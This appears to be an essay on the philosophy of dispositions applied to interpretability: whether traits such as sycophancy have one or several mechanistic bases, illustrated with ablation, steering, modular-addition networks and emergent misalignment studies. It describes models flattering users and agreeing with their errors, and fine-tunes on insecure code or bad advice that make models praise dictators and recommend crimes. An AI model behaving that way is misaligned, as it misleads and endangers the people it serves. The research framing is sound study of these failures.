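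The difficulty for this side is that different dispositions can have the same manifestation. Claustrophobia and acrophobia both produce anxiety, one in enclosed rooms and the other at heights. Vetter replies that the manifestations are more complex than they seem, because they include what causes the anxiety. A claustrophobic person is disposed to be made anxious *by enclosed rooms*, and an acrophobic person to be made anxious *by heights*.

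Bird (2020), in *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, presses the objection with an example from physics. Mass and electric charge both manifest themselves in a force, but they are not the same disposition. Vetter can distinguish them by giving charge a conditional manifestation. For every distance *r* and every charge *q*, if an object with charge *e* is at distance *r* from *q*, it exerts a force

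*F* = ε*eq*/*r*²,

where ε is a constant. Bird complains that the "if" clause looks like a stimulus smuggled back in.

He also argues that we need stimuli to understand the word "easily". A collector might keep a fragile glass in a guarded, shock-proof vault, where it could not easily get broken. The glass is still fragile because very little force would break it, and force is a stimulus. This objection is less convincing, at least against *Dispositions without Conditionals*, where Vetter judges how fragile an object is by how often it breaks across widely varied circumstances. These would include many outside the vault.

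Bird's first complaint seems right, but it doesn't settle how many dispositions a thing has. The enclosed room distinguishes claustrophobia from acrophobia, while the soprano doesn't distinguish one kind of fragility from another, whether we put them in the stimulus or in the manifestation. Both sides therefore need some way to decide which differences between causes matter. Sometimes the answer depends on practical needs. If a prefabricated bridge would break when dropped from a crane but can carry heavy traffic for decades, an engineer needs to know about the two kinds of stress separately.

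The vial shows that adding a stimulus does not always divide a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "to cause death in response to being ingested" as an example of a disposition with both parts stated. Jones and Smith both ingest the poison and both die, so the stimulus and the manifestation are the same for each. The standard view therefore also gives one disposition with two bases, unless we include the drinker's immunity in the stimulus, which we don't usually do. Bird himself says that a coral snake's bite is disposed to kill even if the victim takes an antidote and survives, which treats the antidote as a mask.

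Dividing dispositions as finely as possible still leaves some with two bases. Either dose in the vial would be enough to kill people who are resistant to neither poison, and the stimulus and the death would be the same. The vial's disposition to kill these people therefore has two whole bases. Fine division can turn disjunctive realisation into two dispositions with one basis each, but not where both bases would respond to exactly the same stimulus.

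### What this choice decides in a network

The model described earlier has one mechanism for agreeing with users' mistakes and another for praising their poems. If we distinguish dispositions only by their manifestations, and describe the manifestation here as telling users what they want to hear, the model has one disposition with two bases. If we also distinguish dispositions by their stimuli, and treat a false claim and a bad poem as different stimuli, it has two dispositions with one basis each. The model's weights and every reply it would give are the same under both descriptions, so no experiment on the network could show which is right.

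This choice decides many of the network cases, because researchers often distinguish two mechanisms by finding inputs on which only one of them matters. Such a finding is evidence of two mechanisms, but whether it is also evidence of one trait with two bases depends on how we tell traits apart. It also depends on how we describe the manifestation, since "agreeing" and "praising" are different responses if we describe them narrowly. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids some of this difficulty by tying a trait to a whole distribution of inputs and a single measure. False claims and poems can then belong to one broad stimulus, but only if someone chooses a distribution that includes both.

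How finely we divide a disposition's stimuli makes no difference when two mechanisms would each produce the same reply to the same prompt. A backup mechanism could be like this. Its weights are in the network before anyone disables the main mechanism, and it may be inactive until then only because the main mechanism's activity suppresses it. If so, the main mechanism masks the backup, and the model already has two bases for one disposition.

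## How can one tell two mechanisms from one in a network?

A language model's complete set of weights qualifies as the basis of any of its traits under the 1982 definition, because the weights and the input together determine the probability of every response. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes a neural network as a complete causal graph that fully explains how any input becomes an output. Counting the whole network as the basis therefore gives a trivial answer to how many bases a trait has, which is exactly one.

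This answer is correct but useless, because it gives sycophancy, refusal and knowing the capital of France the same basis. Many of the weights may be irrelevant to sycophancy, and McKitrick's minimally sufficient sets, which contain nothing superfluous, would exclude them. But a weight can't simply be taken out of a network. The computation requires some number in its place, so "removing" a part means choosing a replacement for it.

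At the opposite extreme, we could treat every difference in weights as a difference in basis. Then one step of training would give a model a new basis for everything it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that philosophers did something similar when they described mental states coarsely and brain states finely, so they were bound to find one mental state with many bases. Bechtel and Mundale recommended describing both at the same grain. But it is hard to say what grain of description for an attention head matches "sycophancy", so we also need a rule for which differences between mechanisms matter.

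### Which differences count?

In 2000, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed a rule for deciding whether a capacity has more than one realisation. In a passage quoted in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, he says that realisations count as multiple only "when they differ in causally relevant properties", meaning properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity. For example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are two realisations, because they work on different mechanical principles.

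Shapiro and Thomas Polger later expanded the rule into four conditions, which they summarise in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Applied to two mechanisms for flattery, the conditions are roughly these:

1. One way of classifying things, here by behaviour, puts the two mechanisms in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying them, here by computation, puts them in different kinds.
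3. The features that make them different in computation are among those that make them both produce flattery.
4. The difference is greater than the ordinary variation among mechanisms of one kind, such as the variation in length among the minute hands of watches.

Two attention heads that both copy the user's stated opinion into the reply would fail the test, even if all their weights differed. A head that copies the opinion and a head that responds to signs that the user wants praise would probably pass. Mueller discusses a real case in Pythia 70M, a very small language model that could continue a numbered list with "4". Earlier researchers had found two mechanisms behind this behaviour. One promoted the next item in an ordered list, and the other copied elements of lists from earlier in the text, so the model could arrive at "4" either by counting up or by copying.

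Shapiro's rule covers only part of what we want to know about a single network. Suppose a vial holds two capsules of the same poison, each a lethal dose. Both would kill in the same way, but removing one would not make the vial safe. Two identical mechanisms in a network would likewise be whole plural realisation, though not two *kinds* of mechanism. Someone who says that a trait rests on two mechanisms may therefore mean two copies or two methods. Removing parts can be evidence that each mechanism is sufficient on its own, but to find out whether the methods differ, researchers have to work out what each part computes.

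### Four circuits with the same behaviour

As a toy example, suppose a model flatters users in response to two kinds of input, false claims and bad poems. We can describe its tendency to flatter in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of flattery and the chance of no flattery. With no mechanism active, the log-odds are −2, which is a chance of 1/(1 + *e*²), or 12%. When something fully drives the behaviour, the log-odds are +2, or 88%.

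The network has two parts, A and B. Let *a* be 1 if part A is in place and 0 if a researcher has removed it, and let *b* do the same for B. Here are four ways to connect them:

- In a **series** circuit both parts are necessary, so the log-odds are −2 + 4*ab*.
- In a **summing** circuit each part adds 2, so the log-odds are −2 + 2*a* + 2*b*.
- In a **divided** circuit A handles false claims, with log-odds of −2 + 4*a*, and B handles poems, with log-odds of −2 + 4*b*.
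- In a **backup** circuit B acts only if A is silent, so the log-odds are −2 + 4*a* + 4(1 − *a*)*b*.

| Circuit | Kind of input | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | false claims | 88% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Series | poems | 88% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Summing | false claims | 88% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Summing | poems | 88% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Divided | false claims | 88% | 12% | 88% | 12% |
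| Divided | poems | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Backup | false claims | 88% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Backup | poems | 88% | 88% | 88% | 12% |

The series circuit is a case of partial plural realisation, like the cigarette lighter, and A and B are best seen as two parts of one mechanism. The summing circuit is also a partial case for the disposition to flatter 88% of the time, but a whole one for the weaker disposition to flatter at least half the time. The divided circuit is a case of disjunctive realisation if we count flattery about claims and flattery about poems as one disposition. The backup circuit is a case of whole plural realisation, in which A masks B while A is active.

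All four circuits give 88% when intact, so no amount of chatting with the model would distinguish them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, make this precise. They define an information distance *D*\*, which is how much an average trial can do to separate the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most α takes on average at least

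ln(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. If the experiment is blind to the difference, *D*\* is zero and no number of trials is enough. They built a network with a loop and another without one whose outputs matched exactly for every input at a chosen delay. Input and output gave no evidence about which was which, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The same bound applies to the toy circuits. Removing A gives 12% in a series circuit and 88% in a backup circuit. If we know that a circuit is one of these two, establishing at the 5% level that it is a backup circuit would take about two trials on average. Establishing that a circuit is summing and not series would take about seven, because removing A from a summing circuit gives 50%, which is closer to 12%. In a real network, the difficulty is knowing which parts to remove.

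### What ablation can miss

In the backup circuit, A and B together account for the whole rise from 12% to 88%. But a researcher who removed A, put it back and then removed B would see no change either time, and would naturally conclude that neither part matters. Mueller argues that this is a systematic fault of any method that tests whether the output depends on a part, because an effect with two sufficient causes may not depend on either one. The problem can arise in real language models, where researchers have observed backup attention heads.

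Removing both parts together solves the problem here, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Twelve parts have 4,096 subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study, have more than 10⁴³. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that takes less computation. It disrupts parts of a working network one at a time and restores parts of a disrupted network one at a time.

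The table shows why this helps. Disrupting one part means moving from the "intact" column to "without A" or "without B". This reveals both parts of the series and summing circuits but neither part of the backup circuit. Restoring one part means starting from "without both". Either part alone then brings flattery back to 88% in the backup circuit, while neither has any effect alone in the series circuit. Chen and colleagues call the series, summing and backup circuits AND, ADDER and OR gates, and conclude that disruption, the usual method, can't recover a complete OR gate.

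They also point out that researchers generally prefer the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. If either of two parallel paths would be enough, the smallest circuit contains only one of them, and a search may keep a different one on each run. Researchers who look for the smallest circuit can therefore discard the evidence that a trait has two mechanisms.

Even the complete table can't distinguish some arrangements. Two parts might both run all the time, each enough by itself, like the two snipers. This would give the same percentages as the backup circuit, but recording whether B is active in the intact network would separate the two cases. Strong summing parts can also look like backups. If each part added 4 to the log-odds instead of 2, the intact rate would be 99.8%, and removing either part would reduce it only to 88%. The difference from a backup would be visible in the log-odds,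 which would fall from 6 to 2.

### Dissociations

A researcher could mistake the divided circuit for the summing circuit by testing it on an equal mixture of false claims and poems and reporting only the average. The rates would be 88%, 50%, 50% and 12% for both circuits. The researcher has to score false claims and poems separately to see that A and B do different jobs.

An ablation that affects one kind of input and not the other shows a dissociation, but one dissociation is weak evidence of two mechanisms. Suppose a single mechanism drives flattery about both poems and false claims, but the model is more likely to flatter about poems, with log-odds of +6 for poems and +2 for claims. An ablation that lowers both log-odds by 2 would cut flattery about claims from 88% to 50%, but flattery about poems only from 99.8% to 98%, so the ablated part would appear to handle only claims.

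A double dissociation, in which removing A affects only claims and removing B affects only poems, is much harder to explain with one mechanism. But A and B might still share a good deal. Both might rely on an earlier part of the network that detects what the user hopes to hear, and removing that part would eliminate both kinds of flattery. Whether to call this two mechanisms with a common first stage or one mechanism with two branches is partly a matter of choice, since both describe the same wiring, which the experiments would reveal.

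### What counts as removing a part?

All of this assumes that a part is either present or absent. In practice, researchers remove a part by replacing its activations with zeros, an average, or values from another input, and the choice can reverse the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons (single units inside a layer) whose removal hurt the answers most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a question about a different city also had almost no effect.

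This happened because these neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question. The model relied on them, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to Paris. They were more like the gravity and temperature that a breaking glass depends on than like its bonding. Zeroing a part is therefore a poor way, on its own, to tell whether it belongs to a trait's basis or to the background, so researchers also need the comparison with other inputs.

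Yavuz also tested every subset of a selected group of 12 neurons on two-step questions. One such question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the correct answer, Scar. Overwriting the neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" often made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Across three models, overwriting all 12 neurons reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse it.

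Removing either of two parts of a network can spoil an answer even when only one mechanism produces it. In the series circuit, A and B belong to a single mechanism, and removing either would end the flattery. Yavuz's neurons look more like a large summing circuit, because their effects came close to adding up. Any subset with enough total effect could then change the answer. This would also explain why separate subsets were common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when its preference was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz calls that comparison exploratory, having chosen the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

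### Steering, directions and activations

Steering tests whether a mechanism is sufficient to produce a trait, but not whether the network ordinarily uses it. If part A of the divided circuit is missing and a researcher forces part B to act on a false claim, flattery may rise from 12% to 88%, even though B never otherwise handles false claims.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a reason to take this limitation seriously. It tested directions meant to make a model perform a particular task, at strengths much greater than the model's natural changes in activation. In a Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison directions of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right direction scored 0.54, but three comparison directions did as well or better, at 0.61 to 0.67.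 When the experimenters changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. At least some of that effect therefore came from promoting a particular word rather than recreating the task.

Nor do two directions have to correspond to two mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short mathematical argument. For small interventions, adding a vector *v* to a layer's activations with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately

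α*Jv*,

where *J* is a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each activation. If there is a vector *v*₀ to which the outputs are insensitive, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. The vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ point in different directions and do the same thing. Later layers respond only to the part that the two have in common.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also obtained steering vectors for five traits by two methods. One took the average difference between contrasting prompts, and the other took the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Yet texts generated with the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. The mathematical argument is sound for small interventions, but this experiment is less persuasive.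 The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the second method can produce a vector that points towards negative sentiment instead of positive. If two vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions give similar texts, it may be because neither has much effect.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and count two mechanisms as one, because both can act through the same direction. Suppose that A and B in the divided circuit both write their results along one direction in the residual stream, and later layers produce flattery whenever activity along it is high. Removing the direction would stop both kinds of flattery, and adding it would produce both. The researcher would see a single direction that completely controls the trait, though two separate sets of weights feed into it. Direction experiments find where the mechanisms converge, and somebody then has to trace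 back from there to find the separate sets of weights.

Activations are only indirect evidence about weights. In the backup circuit, for example, B may not show up in the intact model's activations, however many conversations researchers record.

### Do the standards of interpretability pick out one explanation?

Even with complete access to a network, researchers may not be able to tell how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' criteria are enough to single out one explanation of a behaviour. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the team could check every candidate explanation.

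One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons as logic gates. For XOR, this gave 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A second strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match its steps, which gave 159 perfect matches. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network, and a check on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits was consistent with these results.

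Méloux and colleagues showed that the usual criteria are too weak to choose between explanations. Their numbers do not mean that the network computes XOR in 85 ways at once, because so many circuits in so small a network must overlap heavily. Some differences in interpretation also reflect no difference in the network. For example, swapping which activations count as "true" and which as "false" turns every AND gate into an OR gate without changing the network. Their results are compatible with the network having one mechanism or several.

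Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They confirmed in real language models that one task can yield many circuits, then tested whether those circuits do different things. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should give D. They divided words into four bands by frequency and added a mixed condition. Three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

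The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which would usually suggest specialised mechanisms. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word inputs made no reliable difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" and suggest that the search method returns one of several equivalent circuits.

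This negative result is informative only if the tests can detect two mechanisms when they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these networks, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a component.

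The title's "one mechanism" is right by Shapiro's rule, since all the circuits appear to copy in the same way. But the network may still have more than one copy of that mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention redundant pathways as a reason a search can drop different connections on different runs. If each of two such pathways would be enough on its own, they are two copies of one mechanism, like the two capsules of one poison.

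Other circuits do seem to differ in what they do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether different circuits are different mechanisms, by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some explanations capture a model's behaviour better than others, and that some account for only part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Even if they are right, two explanations can fit equally well, so there may be no single best one.

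Stricter tests sometimes leave only one candidate. He and colleagues studied five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They swapped the activations of attention heads between prompts to find which sets of heads carried the answer with them. Of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads, exactly one pair in each model passed their threshold. But raising the threshold changed the number of heads that some models needed, and a larger set that avoids the successful pair might also pass. Finding one small set is enough to show that such a set is sufficient, but researchers have to rule out all the other sets to show that there is no second basis.

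Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and manipulate the network. For the backup circuit, an explanation that mentions only A predicts the intact model's behaviour perfectly but doesn't tell us how to stop the flattery, because removing A still leaves the rate at 88%.

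## Do different models with the same trait have the same basis?

A wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile, but they break because of different structures. The 1982 argument from different materials relies on cases like this. Small networks that do arithmetic once seemed to be a very clear example, but later work has cast doubt on it. Researchers have also closely compared full-sized, fine-tuned language models that show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. These models often have strikingly similar internals, but mainly when their training data were also similar.

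### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks with attention layers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks they studied most closely had learned to place the numbers around a circle. The number *a* sits at the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59,

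and the whole number *k* fixes the order in which the numbers go round.

A network that uses the Clock algorithm adds the two angles. To do this it has to multiply coordinates, because

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

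A network that uses the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 4, and all three midpoints fall on the straight line through 2 and 8. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to. This takes absolute values, which treat opposite points alike, but no multiplication of the inputs. The score for each answer is

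|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor makes the method unreliable for some pairs. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. The networks dealt with this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with 91.4% with three.

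The Pizza network gave fixed, equal attention to both numbers, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate strengths of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. Stronger attention made the Clock more likely, probably because attention can multiply, and wider layers made the Pizza more likely.

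For about two years this looked like a clear case of distinct realisation, with one ability resting on two bases. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accepted that the circuits could differ but argued that they carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together single one out. If this is right, the networks are alike at one level of description and different at a lower one, just as two programs can follow the same search procedure but store their data differently.

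Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denied that the two kinds of network use different circuits. They trained hundreds of networks and re-examined two of the original networks from 2023. In the supposed Clock network, the activity of the neurons that share a circle formed a flat disc, as in the Pizza network. Adding two points produces a disc, whereas adding two angles would produce a ring. They also proved that the Clock pattern cannot arise if neurons respond in a certain simple way and treat the two inputs symmetrically, and they found that trained networks almost always meet these conditions. When a network received the two positions side by side instead of added together, however, its neurons' activity formed a doughnut-shaped surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard this as a version of the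 same solution, because the disc is a projection of the doughnut.

If they are right, the two networks of 2023 differ no more than the steel and aluminium corkscrews did. Some of the original evidence still needs explaining, though. The correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers much more in the Pizza network than in the Clock network. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, the Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Also, only about a third of the one-layer networks in the 2023 study arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later work, and some of them may use other methods.

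The argument from rigid designation requires only that a Clock circuit be possible, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues allow. It doesn't depend on whether ordinary training produces one.

### Parts that change during training

A single network can also keep an ability while the parts that produce it change, which looks like variable realisation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in each model's training on 300 billion tokens. One of the tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The final step relies on attention heads called name movers, which copy the right name.

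In a model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost this role near the end of training, just as a third head took it over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly declined.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. In the name task, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others pass this information on, and the name movers copy the other name. At each saved point, the team measured how much of the relevant effect came from the heads assigned to each step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles.

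Paterson's vial stayed deadly while one poison turned into another. This network is more like a vial in which somebody keeps replacing the poison with more of the same kind. Different heads take over, but they work out the answer in the same way, so the basis changes only if we identify it with particular heads rather than with the method.

Some of the apparent turnover may come from the method used to find circuits, because Bayat Makou and colleagues later found "phantom specialization" in the Pythia models. This doubt applies less to the observations of individual heads, which come from measuring what each head does. Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the algorithm on only one task, copying a name, and they expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Most of the traits that people care about are much harder to define than this task.

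### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that had already learned to be helpful, training them further on a small set of 6,000 pieces of computer code with security flaws. This produced a model that praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

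Researchers usually measure this emergent misalignment by having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues' models gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48.

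Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights alone. In the smallest version, a "rank-1" adapter, a layer that used to turn its input *x* into *Wx* now produces

*Wx* + *s*(*a* · *x*)*b*,

where *s* is a fixed scale, and *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the input, this adapter can only add more or less of the single direction *b*, and *a* determines how much. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that one such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. The change that separates a well-behaved model from a misaligned one can therefore be very small. But the adapter isn't the whole basis of the trait, because the original weights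 have to turn activity along *b* into harmful answers.

Anna Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment direction in each of several models trained on different bad data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most pairs of these directions had a cosine above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from other models also reduced their misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models had converged on the same representation of misalignment.

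Nadaf's explanation for this is that the structure is already in the model before the bad training begins. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions for each of four subjects, including code. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

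Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any bad training, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. Separately trained misaligned models had a direction in common, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.11.

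This is good evidence that the directions matter, though perhaps not only for the *spread* of bad behaviour. Removing them during training stopped the model from learning even the narrow behaviour it was meant to learn, so it may have had little bad behaviour to generalise. The experiments also used only one original model.

If Nadaf is right, we should expect the misaligned models to resemble each other, because they all began with the same weights and bad training strengthened something those weights already contained. But this makes the resemblance weaker evidence that misalignment must always have this basis, since we learn little from it about models that began with different weights.

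### Advice and code

The similar directions that Soligo and colleagues found came largely from models trained on similar data. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to data in other formats. Besides bad advice and insecure code, they used conversations that express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as code, so that a question about music became a request for a function that returns the speaker's favourite kind. The table gives the average cosines they found between directions from different fine-tunes of the same original model.

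| Original model | Training data compared | Same format? | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | yes | 0.77 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | no | 0.18 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | no | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | yes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | no | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | no | −0.12 |

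Format seems to matter more than content. Medical advice and musical tastes gave nearly the same direction when both were written as conversations, but the same medical advice in two formats gave directions with a cosine of only 0.46. Content made some difference too, since the cosine fell to −0.12 when both format and content changed. Six pairs are too few to separate the two effects precisely.

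Different directions can reflect the same mechanism, so Li and colleagues also tried removing them. Their medical fine-tune of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%. When they instead removed from the medical model the direction found in the insecure-code fine-tune, the rate rose to 15.28%.

If both models had relied on activity along one direction, removing that activity should have made both behave better. Activity along the insecure-code direction may have been restraining the medical model, so that removing it exposed more of the model's bad behavior. The removal may instead have disturbed the model in some unrelated way. A comparison with removing random directions would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, the insecure-code direction is clearly not a general switch for misalignment.

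This result is stronger evidence against a single direction than against Nadaf's account. Nadaf found a *set* of several directions, and two directions at right angles can belong to the same set. The medical and insecure-code fine-tunes could both use different parts of one structure for representing reckless speakers. Nadaf's misaligned models from earlier work were all trained on advice, so their cosine of 0.90 agrees with the top row of the table but doesn't test the rows below it.

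Li and colleagues doubt that misaligned models have adopted a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations, and found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer questions. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told four original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. The contrast between an instructed persona and a trained one therefore depends on the model.

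Two other studies suggest a more limited kind of shared mechanism. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. It found moderate to high overlap between the changes that fine-tuning made to activations on the training questions and on unrelated test questions. In experiments with artificial data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the effects of bad training in one subject spread further to others when the original model had learned the task well. This may be because a model uses the same computations in every subject for a task it has learned well, so damage in one subject affects them all. It may use separate computations for each subject when it has learned the task poorly.

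### Three shared attention heads

A shared direction could still have different sources in different models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads that contribute to it. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on medical, financial and sports advice, and found a misalignment direction for each resulting model.

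They then copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model. For each fine-tune, they ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction, and kept the top five as candidates. Three heads appeared in all three lists. If the lists had been drawn at random, the expected number would have been less than 0.001.

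Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour. As each model answered questions, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
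| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads account for about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical one. Some misalignment remains in every model, so these heads are at most part of the basis of the misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between models and measured how much each model preferred fixed bad answers to good ones. Outputs from another model recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the matching positions are, because a head in the same position could have a different function in each model. It doesn't show that the heads carry out identical computations, since their outputs also depend on what earlier layers pass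 to them.

The tests of behaviour used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each in every condition. The medical model also wrote all the example answers used to find the three directions, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. All three fine-tunes learned from advice, and these kinds of data gave similar directions in Li and colleagues' experiments. A fine-tune on insecure code would therefore be a much harder test of whether the three heads are part of a common basis.

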